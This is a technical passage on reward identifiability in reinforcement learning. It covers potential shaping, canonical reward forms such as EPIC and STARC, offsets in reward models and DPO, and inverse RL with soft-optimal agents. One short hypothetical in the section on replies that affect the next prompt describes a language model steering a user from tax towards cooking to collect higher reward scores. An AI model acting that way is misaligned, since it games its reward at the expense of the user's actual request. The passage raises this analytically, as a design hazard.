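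For example, when the only bonus is 0.5 for moving from A to B and z is C, going straight from A to C earns no bonus, while going through B earns 0.5. If R = −F/2, the route through B earns 0.25 less than the direct route before we add the bonus and 0.25 more afterwards, so the optimal route changes.

Doubling the reward also preserves the optimal policies. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about a single F that must preserve the optimal policies of every reward function it is added to. Doubling R adds R itself, so the added term changes with the reward function.

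The proof assumes that any state could follow any other, but a designer often knows that some transitions are impossible. Even before knowing where the walls of a grid maze are, a designer knows that a robot can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves that potential shaping is still the only safe addition if, whenever the agent might go from one state to either of two others, different actions could lead to the two. The unknown maze meets this condition.

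### The constant is a constant potential

If every state has the same potential Φ, shaping adds γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ to every transition. To add a constant c we therefore need

Φ = −c/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.5 and c = 1, the potential Φ is −2, and the reward for each transition increases by 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1. Every value rises by −Φ = c/(1 − γ), which agrees with the earlier result from Bellman's equation.

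At γ = 1, a constant potential adds nothing, because the potential added for the next state cancels the potential subtracted for the current one. Adding a constant to each step is then no longer potential shaping, and it can make an undiscounted agent prolong or shorten an episode. When every episode lasts exactly T steps, the constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. We can express it as potential shaping by letting the potential depend on time as well, an extension that Jenner and colleagues also derive. A potential of ct at time t adds c(t + 1) − ct = c to each step, and every policy ends with the same potential, cT.

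Other kinds of evidence can reveal part of the potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the exact total reward of every complete trajectory can rule out all potentials except those that are zero in every possible starting state. Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories reveal less, because they determine the totals only up to scale and a constant. Skalse and colleagues show that this constant corresponds to a potential that is the same in all starting states. In both cases, the rewards of transitions the agent can never reach also remain unknown.

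### Why state rewards have only the constant

Potential shaping has one free number per state, but the theorem about state rewards leaves only one in total, because most potentials turn a state reward into a reward that is no longer a state reward.

Suppose two state rewards collected on arrival differ by d(s′), and this difference is potential shaping:

d(s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for every s and s′.

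If s changes while s′ stays fixed, the left side stays the same, so the potential Φ must be constant, and so must d. This argument relies on every pair of states, which is one reason the theorem requires agreement in all environments.

If the agent collects rewards on leaving a state, the difference is d(s) instead. Changing s′ while keeping s fixed doesn't change d(s), so γΦ(s′) must be constant, and so must Φ if γ is above zero. If γ is zero, the condition becomes d(s) = −Φ(s). Choosing Φ = −d satisfies it for any d, so all state rewards are equivalent, as before.

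Potential shaping also explains why the two conventions usually lead to the same behaviour. Start with the departure reward θ(s) and use θ itself as the potential:

θ(s) + γθ(s′) − θ(s) = γθ(s′).

The result is the arrival reward, multiplied by γ. The factor is the same one by which departure rewards shrank the differences between policies.

### Two discount factors

The shaping formula includes the discount factor, so an addition that preserves one agent's optimal behaviour can change the behaviour of an agent that discounts differently. We designed the earlier potential of 1 on B for γ = 0.5. An agent with γ = 0.3 should stay in A, which is worth 0.714, because always leaving is worth 0.673. The potential adds a reward of 0.5 for moving to B and a penalty of 1 for leaving B. This agent discounts the penalty to 0.3, so it gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 on each round. Leaving is now worth 0.879, so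 the agent leaves.

Only constants are safe for both. Suppose the same addition is potential shaping for two different discount factors, γ₁ with potential Φ₁ and γ₂ with potential Φ₂. Setting the two formulas equal and moving the terms gives

γ₁Φ₁(s′) − γ₂Φ₂(s′) = Φ₁(s) − Φ₂(s) for every s and s′.

The left side can't change with s and the right side can't change with s′, so both sides must equal some fixed number k. The right side then says that Φ₂ = Φ₁ − k. Substituting this into the left side gives

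Φ₁ = k(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂),

which is the same for every state. The addition is therefore a constant, so an observer who can watch behaviour at two discount factors can hope to rule out all other potentials.

### When an episode stops

Shaping rewards can change the optimal policy if a program stops adding them when an episode ends, as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an agent can end the episode in one goal for a reward of 0 or in another for a reward of 100. The first goal has a potential of 1000, the second has 10, and the starting state has 0. After shaping, the first goal is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

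As with an added constant, the problem is that the program leaves out the rewards after the episode ends. If the agent stayed in the first goal forever, it would get a shaping reward of −(1 − γ) × 1000 at each step. Discounted to the moment of arrival, these penalties total −1000, which exactly cancels the 1000 for getting there.

If an episode stops after N steps, its shaped return is

original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

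The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the agent finishes and, with discounting, on when. Even with a single goal, a positive potential at that goal gives the agent a reason to hurry, and a negative one gives it a reason to delay. Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero in whichever state the episode ends. If a time limit ends the episode in an ordinary state, that state's potential counts as zero for that episode only and can keep its usual value in other episodes.

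Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work because the potential of the state just before the end remains in the return. The agent may then pick the wrong goal because it passes through that state on the way.

The same rule produces the single end-of-episode reward from the previous section. If the potential is −c/(1 − γ) in every state before the end and 0 at the end, the rule adds c to the reward for each step before the last and c/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last step.

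Some researchers deliberately break the rule that the final potential must be zero. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) consider tasks that give a reward only at a goal. With a final potential of zero, all episodes that begin at the same start and miss the goal have the same return, so the returns don't show which attempts came closest. The researchers keep non-zero final potentials to encourage exploration and use the same experience to train a second learner on the original rewards. They prove that the second learner still converges to the optimal policy, provided the learning algorithm can learn from actions another policy chose.

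### Choosing one representative

Setting one state's reward to zero no longer picks a unique member of each class, because each class now has one free number per state. To compare reward functions, researchers need a rule that removes the whole potential.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, by Gleave and colleagues, does this by averaging. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s, with the action and the next state drawn from fixed distributions that have nothing to do with the real environment, and let m̄ be the average of m over states. The canonical reward is

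R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

This transformation shapes R with m as the potential and then shifts it by a constant, so the result stays in the same class. If we shape R by Φ first, m(s) changes by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential, and Φ cancels out of the formula. The paper's EPIC distance is computed from the correlation between two canonical rewards across a chosen set of transitions, so it also ignores positive scaling.

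When state rewards are collected on arrival, m equals the average state reward, m̄, for every s, so the formula simplifies to θ(s′) − m̄. With equal weights on all states, EPIC's canonical form is therefore the same as the mean-zero rule.

The STARC approach of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues uses the environment's real transition probabilities. One of its canonical forms starts from the value V(s) of some policy chosen in advance and takes the average of

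R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

over the next states that action a can lead to. Shaping by Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels here too. The averaging removes another ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. If an action leads to A or B with equal probability, it makes no difference in that environment whether the agent gets 1 in A and 0 in B or the other way round. STARC then divides by the size of the canonical reward before measuring distances. As with the min–max rule, this would discard useful information if known task rewards had already set the unit.

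Another STARC option is to choose the shortest member of the class, the one with the smallest sum of squares. Jenner and colleagues use the same idea for potential shaping alone. If all transitions have equal weight, the shortest member is the one for which, at every state,

sum of rewards on transitions out = γ × sum of rewards on transitions in.

They call such a reward divergence-free, by analogy with physics, and prove that each class contains exactly one.

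The table shows all three rules applied to θ in the three-state environment. The value-based form uses the policy of always staying in A, for which V = (1, 0.2, 1). The shortest form counts each of the four possible moves once.

| Move | Under θ | With a potential of 1 on B | EPIC | Value-based | Shortest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.080 |
| A to B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.046 |
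| B to C | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.023 |
| C to A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.011 |

Each rule gives the same result for the shaped reward in the third column as for θ, as long as the shaping applies to all transitions, including impossible ones. All the columns also lead to the same behaviour. The value-based form is the easiest to read: the only move that matters is leaving A, which costs 0.2 each time. That policy happens to be optimal for θ, and Klassen recommends a potential close to the optimal values because it makes learning easy. (Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner can get the same updates by starting from the potential as its value estimates.)

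The three rules assume different things about the environment. EPIC doesn't use transition probabilities, so two reward functions at distance zero produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment. But it needs a reward for every conceivable transition, and Jenner and colleagues object that this includes transitions known to be impossible. Suppose someone assigns a reward of 100 to moving directly from C to B, which the agent can never do. With equal weights, EPIC's canonical reward for moving from B to C rises from −0.6 to about 10.4, although behaviour in this environment stays the same.

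Jenner and colleagues' shortest form needs only a list of possible transitions and a weight for each. STARC needs the transition probabilities, and two rewards that count as the same under STARC in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. EPIC therefore seems the safer choice for a reward that someone might use in any environment, and STARC for a reward meant for one known environment.

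## When may the offset differ from state to state?

A per-state offset usually changes behaviour because the agent can head for the states with larger offsets. It doesn't change behaviour if the agent's actions don't affect which states come next. For example, a doctor on duty can't choose the next patient, so a bonus for every patient with a broken leg, whatever the treatment, gives the doctor no reason to treat anyone differently.

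Suppose that taking action a in state s earns R(s, a), and that the next state depends on s but not on a. If we add an offset f(s), the value of a policy π from s₀ (as a discounted total, without the factor 1 − γ) becomes

E[ Σ γᵗ (R(s_t, a_t) + f(s_t)) ] = V^π(s₀) + E[ Σ γᵗ f(s_t) ].

The states s₀, s₁, s₂, … have the same probabilities under every policy, so the last term is the same for every policy and the ranking doesn't change.

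This offset is potential shaping again, at least on average. If F(s) is the last term for an agent that starts in s, then F(s) = f(s) + γE[F(s′)], so f(s) = F(s) − γE[F(s′)], which is the average amount that shaping with potential −F adds. If the action affected the next state, this average would depend on the action, and the shaping would no longer amount to an offset f(s).

To see what goes wrong in that case, suppose an agent makes two choices and doesn't discount. Going left earns 1 and leads to A, while going right earns 0 and leads to B. In both A and B, the best action earns 2. The table shows the effect of adding 3 to the reward of every action in B, both when the agent's first action decides between A and B and when a coin toss does.

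| | Total for going left | Total for going right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action decides, no offset | 3 | 2 |
| The action decides, 3 added in B | 3 | 5 |
| A coin decides, no offset | 3 | 2 |
| A coin decides, 3 added in B | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The offset draws the agent to B only if the agent can choose to go there. Once the agent is in B, the same action is best with or without the offset.

An agent can often influence only some parts of the state. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mobile phone network whose controller loses reward for every customer with a slow connection. Much of that reward depends on the number of customers and the weather, which the controller can't change. They prove that if one part of the reward depends only on such outside factors, Bellman's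 equation splits in two, and only the equation for the remaining reward involves a choice of action. A policy that is optimal for the remaining reward is therefore optimal for the full reward.

### Prompts and responses

The most common use of this result is in reward models for language models. A reward model is a network that assigns a score r(x, y) to a prompt x and a response y. The prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. Developers usually draw prompts from a fixed collection, so a response does not affect the next prompt. Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the scores then does not change which responses are best.

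A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but this makes no difference as long as the developer adds f(x) only once per response. Adding it at every token would favour long or short responses, depending on its sign, just as a constant does in a task that can end early.

Developers usually train reward models on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this model gives each response a positive strength, and a response wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. If the strengths are the exponentials of the scores, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

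exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Adding f(x) to both scores multiplies both strengths by exp f(x), a factor that cancels in the probability of winning. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 12 and 11. As with segments of equal length, no number of choices can determine the offset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute utility.

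Comparisons between responses to different prompts would remove most of this freedom. Skalse and colleagues show that the potential must then be the same in every starting state, as it must with lotteries over trajectories. Each prompt is a starting state here, so the only remaining freedom would be to add the same constant for all prompts. But someone would have to make these comparisons, judging, for example, whether a good poem is better than a correct answer about tax.

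### The equivalence class in direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f. They prove that equivalent functions predict the same preferences, including rankings of more than two responses. They also prove that equivalent functions have the same optimal policy in the usual training problem, which is to choose a policy π that maximises

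E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

π_ref is the reference model, normally the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It measures how far π has moved from the reference model, and β > 0 sets the price of moving.

To solve the problem, define

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

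r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r) for each prompt. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_r is the only optimal policy.

Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the optimal policy π_r stays the same. Conversely, if r and r′ have the same optimal policy, the terms containing the policy cancel when we subtract their formulas, leaving r − r′ = β log Z(x) − β log Z′(x), which depends only on the prompt. Two rewards therefore have the same optimal policy exactly when they differ by a function of the prompt. Rescaling the reward generally changes the policy because β is fixed, and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

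### One representative for each class

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model π on people's choices without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with β log(π/π_ref) and adjusts π until the formula fits the choices. This new reward equals the original reward minus β log Z(x), so the two belong to the same class.

Each class contains only one reward function of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. If β log(π/π_ref) and β log(π′/π_ref) differ by f(x), which depends only on the prompt x, then π′ = π · exp(f(x)/β). For each prompt, the probabilities under π and π′ both sum to 1, so exp(f(x)/β) must be 1 and f(x) must be 0.

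The rule plays the same role as setting a reference state's reward to zero, but it has to fix one number per prompt, while the reference state fixes one number overall. The closest equivalent would be to pick a reference response for every prompt and give it a score of zero. Here are both rules for a prompt with three possible responses and β = 1:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under π_ref | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
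| Reward r | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability under π_r | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Canonical reward with y₁ as the reference | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Canonical reward in DPO | −0.33 | 0.67 | −1.33 |

Adding 10 to all three rewards would change only the row for r. Both rules give the same differences between responses, but a positive score means something different under each. With a reference response, it means that the response is better than y₁, while in DPO it means that the response is more probable than it was under the reference model.

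The reference rule needs only one reward per prompt, whereas Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which has far too many terms to compute. DPO avoids the sum because a language model's probabilities already add up to 1. DPO's representative also depends on β. With β = 0.1, the amount subtracted is closer to the highest reward, and the scores become −0.88, 0.12 and −1.88. With a very large β, the amount subtracted is close to the average reward under π_ref.

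Subtracting β log Z(x) also removes information about how good the reference model's responses to a prompt were, so DPO scores are a poor way to compare responses to different prompts.

### Comparing scores across prompts

The offset matters when a developer compares responses to different prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large collection as training data. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt doesn't change how that prompt's responses rank against each other, but it may push all of them into the selection.

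Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect of removing the offset. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with four responses per prompt, each with a human helpfulness rating from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored the responses, and the researchers kept the 454 with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after centring, which meant subtracting from each score the average score of twelve newly generated responses to the same prompt.

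Centring lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. With raw scores, the average was between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Centring replaced 23% to 50% of the selected responses. On a second set of prompts, where a program checked whether responses followed instructions, centring lowered the share that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points.

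So the offsets carried useful information about which prompts had good responses. This is surprising for the three models trained on pairwise choices, because that training does not determine the offset. Yet centring lowered their performance by 0.15 to 0.33 points, compared with only 0.07 to 0.15 for the three models trained on individual ratings. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), which found that a prompt's average score is predictable, suggests two explanations. The training data usually contain many prompts with few responses each, so using a single scale across prompts may help a network generalise. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

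But the offsets may not be informative. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried to calibrate the scores by giving separate weights to a prompt's average score and to each response's distance from it. They fitted the weights on half the prompts, tested them on the other half, and found no clear improvement over raw scores.

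Training on ratings can determine the offset directly. The squared error over a prompt's responses has two parts, one for the differences between responses and one for the gap between the average score and the average rating. An offset changes only the second part. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with both parts, with the first part alone, and with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. They used 5,239 prompts for training and 1,123 for testing, and ran each version with five random seeds.

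For the larger of two model sizes, training with the correct averages improved the selected responses by 0.118 points over training without averages and by 0.111 points over training with shuffled averages. But the models trained without averages were slightly better at ranking two responses to the same prompt (76.1% correct against 75.3%), so a developer who chose a model by that accuracy would have picked the worse one for selecting data. It is less clear how much this affects the final language model, because a preliminary experiment that fine-tuned on raw and centred selections detected no difference.

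### Thresholds and combined scores

A fixed threshold also depends on the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, the thresholds for five of the six models kept 46% to 60%. Some of this increase may reflect better responses, since the responses in the two datasets came from different sources. Even so, a developer who expected to keep 30% would get a very different amount of data.

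When several reward models are combined, adding a constant to one model's scores can change which response ranks higher, even within one prompt. Suppose one model gives two responses the scores (2, 1) and another gives them (0, 3). A cautious developer might use the lower score for each response, which gives (0, 1), so the second response ranks higher. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions about preferences, but the lower scores become (2, 1), and the first response now ranks higher. Averaging the scores avoids this problem because the averages change from (1, 2) to (6, 7), and the second response stays ahead by 1.

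Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when models have different offsets. If the offsets are far enough apart, the minimum is always the score from the model with the lowest offset. To fix this, they add a small training penalty proportional to the square of the sum of each pair's scores. (The published formula adds the penalty to a quantity that training maximises, so its sign looks like a mistake.) Scores of 3 and 1 would become 1 and −1, as under the mean-zero rule. Models trained on individual ratings don't need the penalty.

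The penalty suits comparisons within a prompt, but it also pulls a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones towards the same average. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar adjustment for software-engineering agents. The method fits Bradley–Terry scores to attempts at the same task with the same outcome, then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The paper's reason is that the scores don't form a shared scale across tasks. Dividing also magnifies small differences, as in the min–max rule.

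### When a reply affects the next prompt

In a conversation, the prompt includes everything written so far, and each reply influences what the user writes next. Treating each reply as a separate task ensures that no offset f(x) changes the optimal behaviour, but Knox and colleagues object that the developers of several chat models treated replies this way without explaining why.

If developers instead trained a model to maximise its total score over a conversation, the offset could draw it towards certain topics, as it drew the agent to B. Suppose a reward model gives every reply about cooking 3 points more than an equally good reply about tax. The language model could then raise its total score by steering a user who asked about tax towards cooking.

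One way to remove the offset is to subtract the highest score available in each state, so that the best reply always gets zero. Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. It works if the scores are advantages. If they are rewards, the subtraction is itself an offset that can differ from state to state and can change which policy is optimal, so Knox and colleagues advise against it.

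## How much more freedom remains when only one environment is observed?

If an observer can watch an agent in every environment, under every task reward, only a common constant stays hidden. With a single environment, more can stay hidden. Suppose a hiker starts in a car park, walks either to a lake or to a summit, and stays there. The hiker is in the car park exactly once, whichever path they take. If we count that first visit and let γ = 0.5, the shares of time are:

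| | Car park | Lake | Summit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the lake | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Go to the summit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The car park's reward adds the same amount to both plans. (If the hiker collects rewards only on arrival, it adds nothing to either.) An observer therefore can't learn this reward, whatever task rewards they offer. If the lake's reward is 0 and the summit's is 0.3, a hiker whose reward for the car park is 5 behaves the same as one whose reward for it is 0. But if the car park starts to allow overnight stays, the hiker whose reward is 5 will never leave it.

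As before, adding a vector v to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal if v has the same dot product with every policy's occupancy. The all-ones vector always meets this condition. In this environment, every vector of the form (x, y, y) meets it, so two numbers can be chosen freely instead of one.

### Counting what stays hidden

We can count the free dimensions of v without listing all the policies. Let u(s) be the total discounted reward that v adds for an agent now in state s, including v(s) itself. Adding v does not change the optimal behaviour if, in every state, all actions give the same expected u at the next state. Each comparison between two actions in a state therefore gives one linear equation in u. The number of free dimensions is the number of states minus the number of independent equations.

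The hiker's one choice gives the equation u(lake) = u(summit), which leaves 3 − 1 = 2 free directions. In the three-state environment from earlier sections, the agent chooses only in A, where it can stay or move to B. This gives u(A) = u(B), which again leaves two free directions. One is the constant, and the other is (0, 1, −2), which cancels over the loop through B and C, as shown earlier.

If the agent could also stay in B, there would be a second equation, u(B) = u(C), and only the constant would remain undetermined. In an environment with n states, it takes at least n − 1 independent comparisons to determine u up to a constant.

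### What a single optimal policy shows

An observer who can't vary the task reward, and who sees one optimal policy, learns much less. The condition by Ng and Russell that appeared in the matrix proof describes exactly which rewards Y make a policy π optimal. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ Y ≥ 0.

For each state, the vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹Y gives the discounted total reward of an agent that starts there and follows π, including the reward for the starting state. With n states and k actions, at most n(k − 1) of the inequalities are nontrivial.

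In the three-state environment, let the rewards of A, B and C be x, y and z, and suppose the agent stays in A. With γ = 0.5, the total is 2x from A and y + z/2 + x/2 from B. Staying is optimal if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

3x ≥ 2y + z.

This is the only inequality, since the agent has no choice in B or C. It allows half of all possible reward functions. For example, B could be worth 100 to an agent that values A at 0.5, as long as C is worth −198.5 or less. The allowed reward functions form a cone, which means any positive multiple of an allowed reward function is also allowed, and so is the sum of any two.

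The table shows how the set shrinks as the observer learns more about an agent with θ = (0.5, 0.7, −0.3).

| What the observer knows | Rewards that fit |
| --- | --- |
| Staying in A is optimal | 3x ≥ 2y + z (half of the space, with its boundary) |
| Staying in A is the only optimal policy | 3x > 2y + z (the same half, without its boundary) |
| The optimal policies here for every task reward | 3x = 2y + z + 0.4 (a plane) |
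| The optimal policies for every task reward in every environment | θ plus a constant (a line) |

The first two rows differ only by the boundary, but knowing the whole set of optimal policies can narrow down the reward much more than knowing just one. Suppose the person's reward is (0.5, 0.7, 0.1), so that 3x = 2y + z and both policies are optimal. If the person stays, an observer who sees only that policy can again rule out just half of the space. An observer who knows that both policies are optimal can rule out everything except the plane 3x = 2y + z.

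A single policy doesn't sort rewards into separate classes. The zero reward fits both an agent that stays and one that leaves, while θ fits only the agent that stays. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the policy is maximally supportive, meaning that it includes every optimal action. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, but argue that violating it does little harm when the goal is to find an optimal policy. The learned reward then treats some optimal actions as suboptimal, but it doesn't make any bad action optimal.

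### A catalogue of hidden changes

Skalse and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to rewards on transitions, R(s, a, s′), and to many types of evidence. For each type, they prove which changes to the reward leave the evidence exactly the same, assuming unlimited data and known transition probabilities. Some of their results are:

| Evidence | Changes that leave it the same |
| --- | --- |
| The value of every action in every state | Redistribution over next states |
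| A softmax policy, which favours better actions without always taking them | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The total reward of every complete trajectory from a starting state | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and any change to unreachable transitions |

Redistribution over next states, the ambiguity that STARC's averaging removes, means any change from R₁ to R₂ that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same:

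E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)], averaging over the next states s′ that follow s and a.

One can therefore change the rewards of impossible transitions at will, because they have no weight in the average.

The third row of the table allows the most freedom. Any reward with the same optimal policies can be constructed by first choosing any number Ψ(s) as each state's new value. The expected reward must then equal Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] for every optimal action and be less than that expression for every other action. A softmax policy also determines how much less. In the three-state environment, leaving A falls short of staying by 0.2 (without the factor 1 − γ), but optimal behaviour shows only that this shortfall is positive.

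Despite this freedom, every type of evidence in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Evidence is enough for a purpose if all the reward functions consistent with it serve that purpose equally well.

Comparisons between pieces of behaviour by a judge who never makes mistakes can fail to determine which behaviour is optimal. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 for certain or toss a coin for 3 or nothing, and every later reward is zero. The toss is worth 1.5 on average, so the agent should toss. Changing the 3 to 1.5 leaves every comparison the same, but the toss is now worth only 0.75 on average, so the agent should take the 1. A judge who makes more mistakes when the totals are close would reveal the difference between 3 and 1.5.

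An observer who had both action values and trajectory totals could also determine the reward of every reachable transition, which neither determines alone. Action values rule out shaping but leave redistribution open, while trajectory totals rule out redistribution and leave open only the shaping in the table. Any change consistent with both would have to be potential shaping that adds nothing on average to any action, which means Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)]. With γ below 1, the only bounded solution is Φ = 0.

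### Slightly different dynamics

This freedom can do harm when the transition probabilities change. Suppose an action used to lead to A or B with equal probability, with a reward of 1 either way. Redistribution lets us replace these rewards with 1 + x for A and 1 − x for B, for any x. If the action now leads to A with probability 0.6, its expected reward becomes 1 + 0.2x. With x = −50, that is −9 instead of 1.

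Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state and action where the dynamics differ, some redistribution of reward under the old dynamics produces any chosen expected reward under the new ones. Two different probability distributions over next states give two independent linear equations, so one can solve for rewards that satisfy both. The same problem affects any evidence computable from action values, including optimal and softmax policies.

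This is a worst case. A learning method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to select x = −50, even though the data don't rule it out. The proof also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, and the exact value of every action fully determines the reward.

### Agents that usually choose better actions

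An optimal agent shows which action is best but not by how much. A soft-optimal agent takes every action sometimes, and takes better ones more often. Write r(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s. The agent's choice probabilities are

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / exp V(s),

where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions.

Here V is a smooth version of the highest action value that accounts for the agent also choosing softly in the future. The Boltzmann-rational agent from earlier sections uses the same exponential rule, but with the values an optimal agent would achieve.

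Economists and computer scientists explain these probabilities differently. In the economists' account, which Rawat and Rust review, a person always picks the best action, but each action's reward includes a random part that only the person sees. If this part follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, an outsider sees actions chosen with the probabilities above. Computer scientists instead use entropy regularisation, the bonus for unpredictability mentioned earlier. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about unpredictability for its own sake, but nobody can tell from the choices alone which account is right. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts lead to the same equations when the random part has mean zero and the scales match.

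Taking logarithms shows what these choices reveal. Since log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), we have

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An observer who knows π, γ and the transition probabilities can put any function V into this formula and get a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, and no other rewards explain it. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards and n(k − 1) independent choice probabilities, which leaves n numbers open, one per state. The reward is therefore often called "identified up to a function of the state". That function is V, which appears twice in the formula, as in potential shaping. Because the second term depends on the action, one can't simply add any f(s) to the reward.

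If the reward depends only on the state, V can't make the shaping terms depend on the action. The reward is then identified up to a constant exactly when actions can influence the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state. This is the condition from Kang's lecture note, and counting equations led to it too. The three-state environment doesn't meet it, because actions can't influence the expected next value of a function that is equal in A and B but different in C. If the agent could also stay in B, the environment would meet the condition.

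So for state rewards, watching a soft-optimal agent in one task reveals as much as watching an optimal agent in the same environment under every possible task reward. The soft-optimal agent's occasional worse choices provide the information that varying the task reward would, as long as the observer knows how strongly the agent responds to differences in value. They also take the agent to every state it can reach, whereas an optimal agent that stays in A never shows what it would do elsewhere.

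### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists usually choose one reward from the set by picking a reference action in each state and setting its reward to zero. In a well-known study of bus engines, which Kang uses as an example, the reference action is replacing the engine. Since V(s) = Q(s, a) − log π(a | s), the zero reward gives

V(s) = −log π(a_ref | s) + γE[V(s′)],

where the expectation is over the next states after the reference action. Like Bellman's equation, this has exactly one bounded solution. The observer solves it for V and then uses the earlier formula to find all the other rewards.

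For example, a van owner with γ = 0.5 decides each year whether to keep or replace the van's engine. Replacing it costs 5 minus its resale value, which is 4 if the engine is new and 0 if it has aged. Running an aged engine costs 2 a year. A new engine that the owner keeps has aged by the following year. With these rewards, a soft-optimal owner keeps a new engine 41% of the time and an aged one 84%.

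An observer who sees only these percentages sets the reward for replacing to zero. For a new engine, V is then −log 0.59 + 0.5V, which gives about 1.06. For an aged engine, V is −log 0.16 + 0.5 × 1.06, or about 2.35. (The figures come from unrounded percentages.) The resulting rewards are:

| | True reward | With replacing set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a new engine | 0 | −1 |
| Replace a new engine | −1 | 0 |
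| Keep an aged engine | −2 | 1 |
| Replace an aged engine | −5 | 0 |

The two columns lead to the same choices, although they look very different and the second even makes running an aged engine seem rewarding. Kang calls the rule a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward with zeros for the reference action can explain any soft-optimal behaviour. This holds as long as the dynamics stay the same.

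Suppose a manufacturer brings out an engine that never ages, with the same price and resale value. Keeping and replacing both leave the owner with a new engine next year, so only the immediate rewards matter. Keeping is better by 1 under the true reward, and the owner does it 73% of the time. The normalised reward makes keeping worse by 1, so it predicts 27%.

The error comes from the −1 for keeping a new engine. In the original environment, keeping a new engine means that a later replacement will cost 5 instead of 1. The normalised reward sets every replacement to zero, so this loss has to be included earlier, as a penalty for keeping the new engine. The penalty stays in the reward even when engines no longer age.

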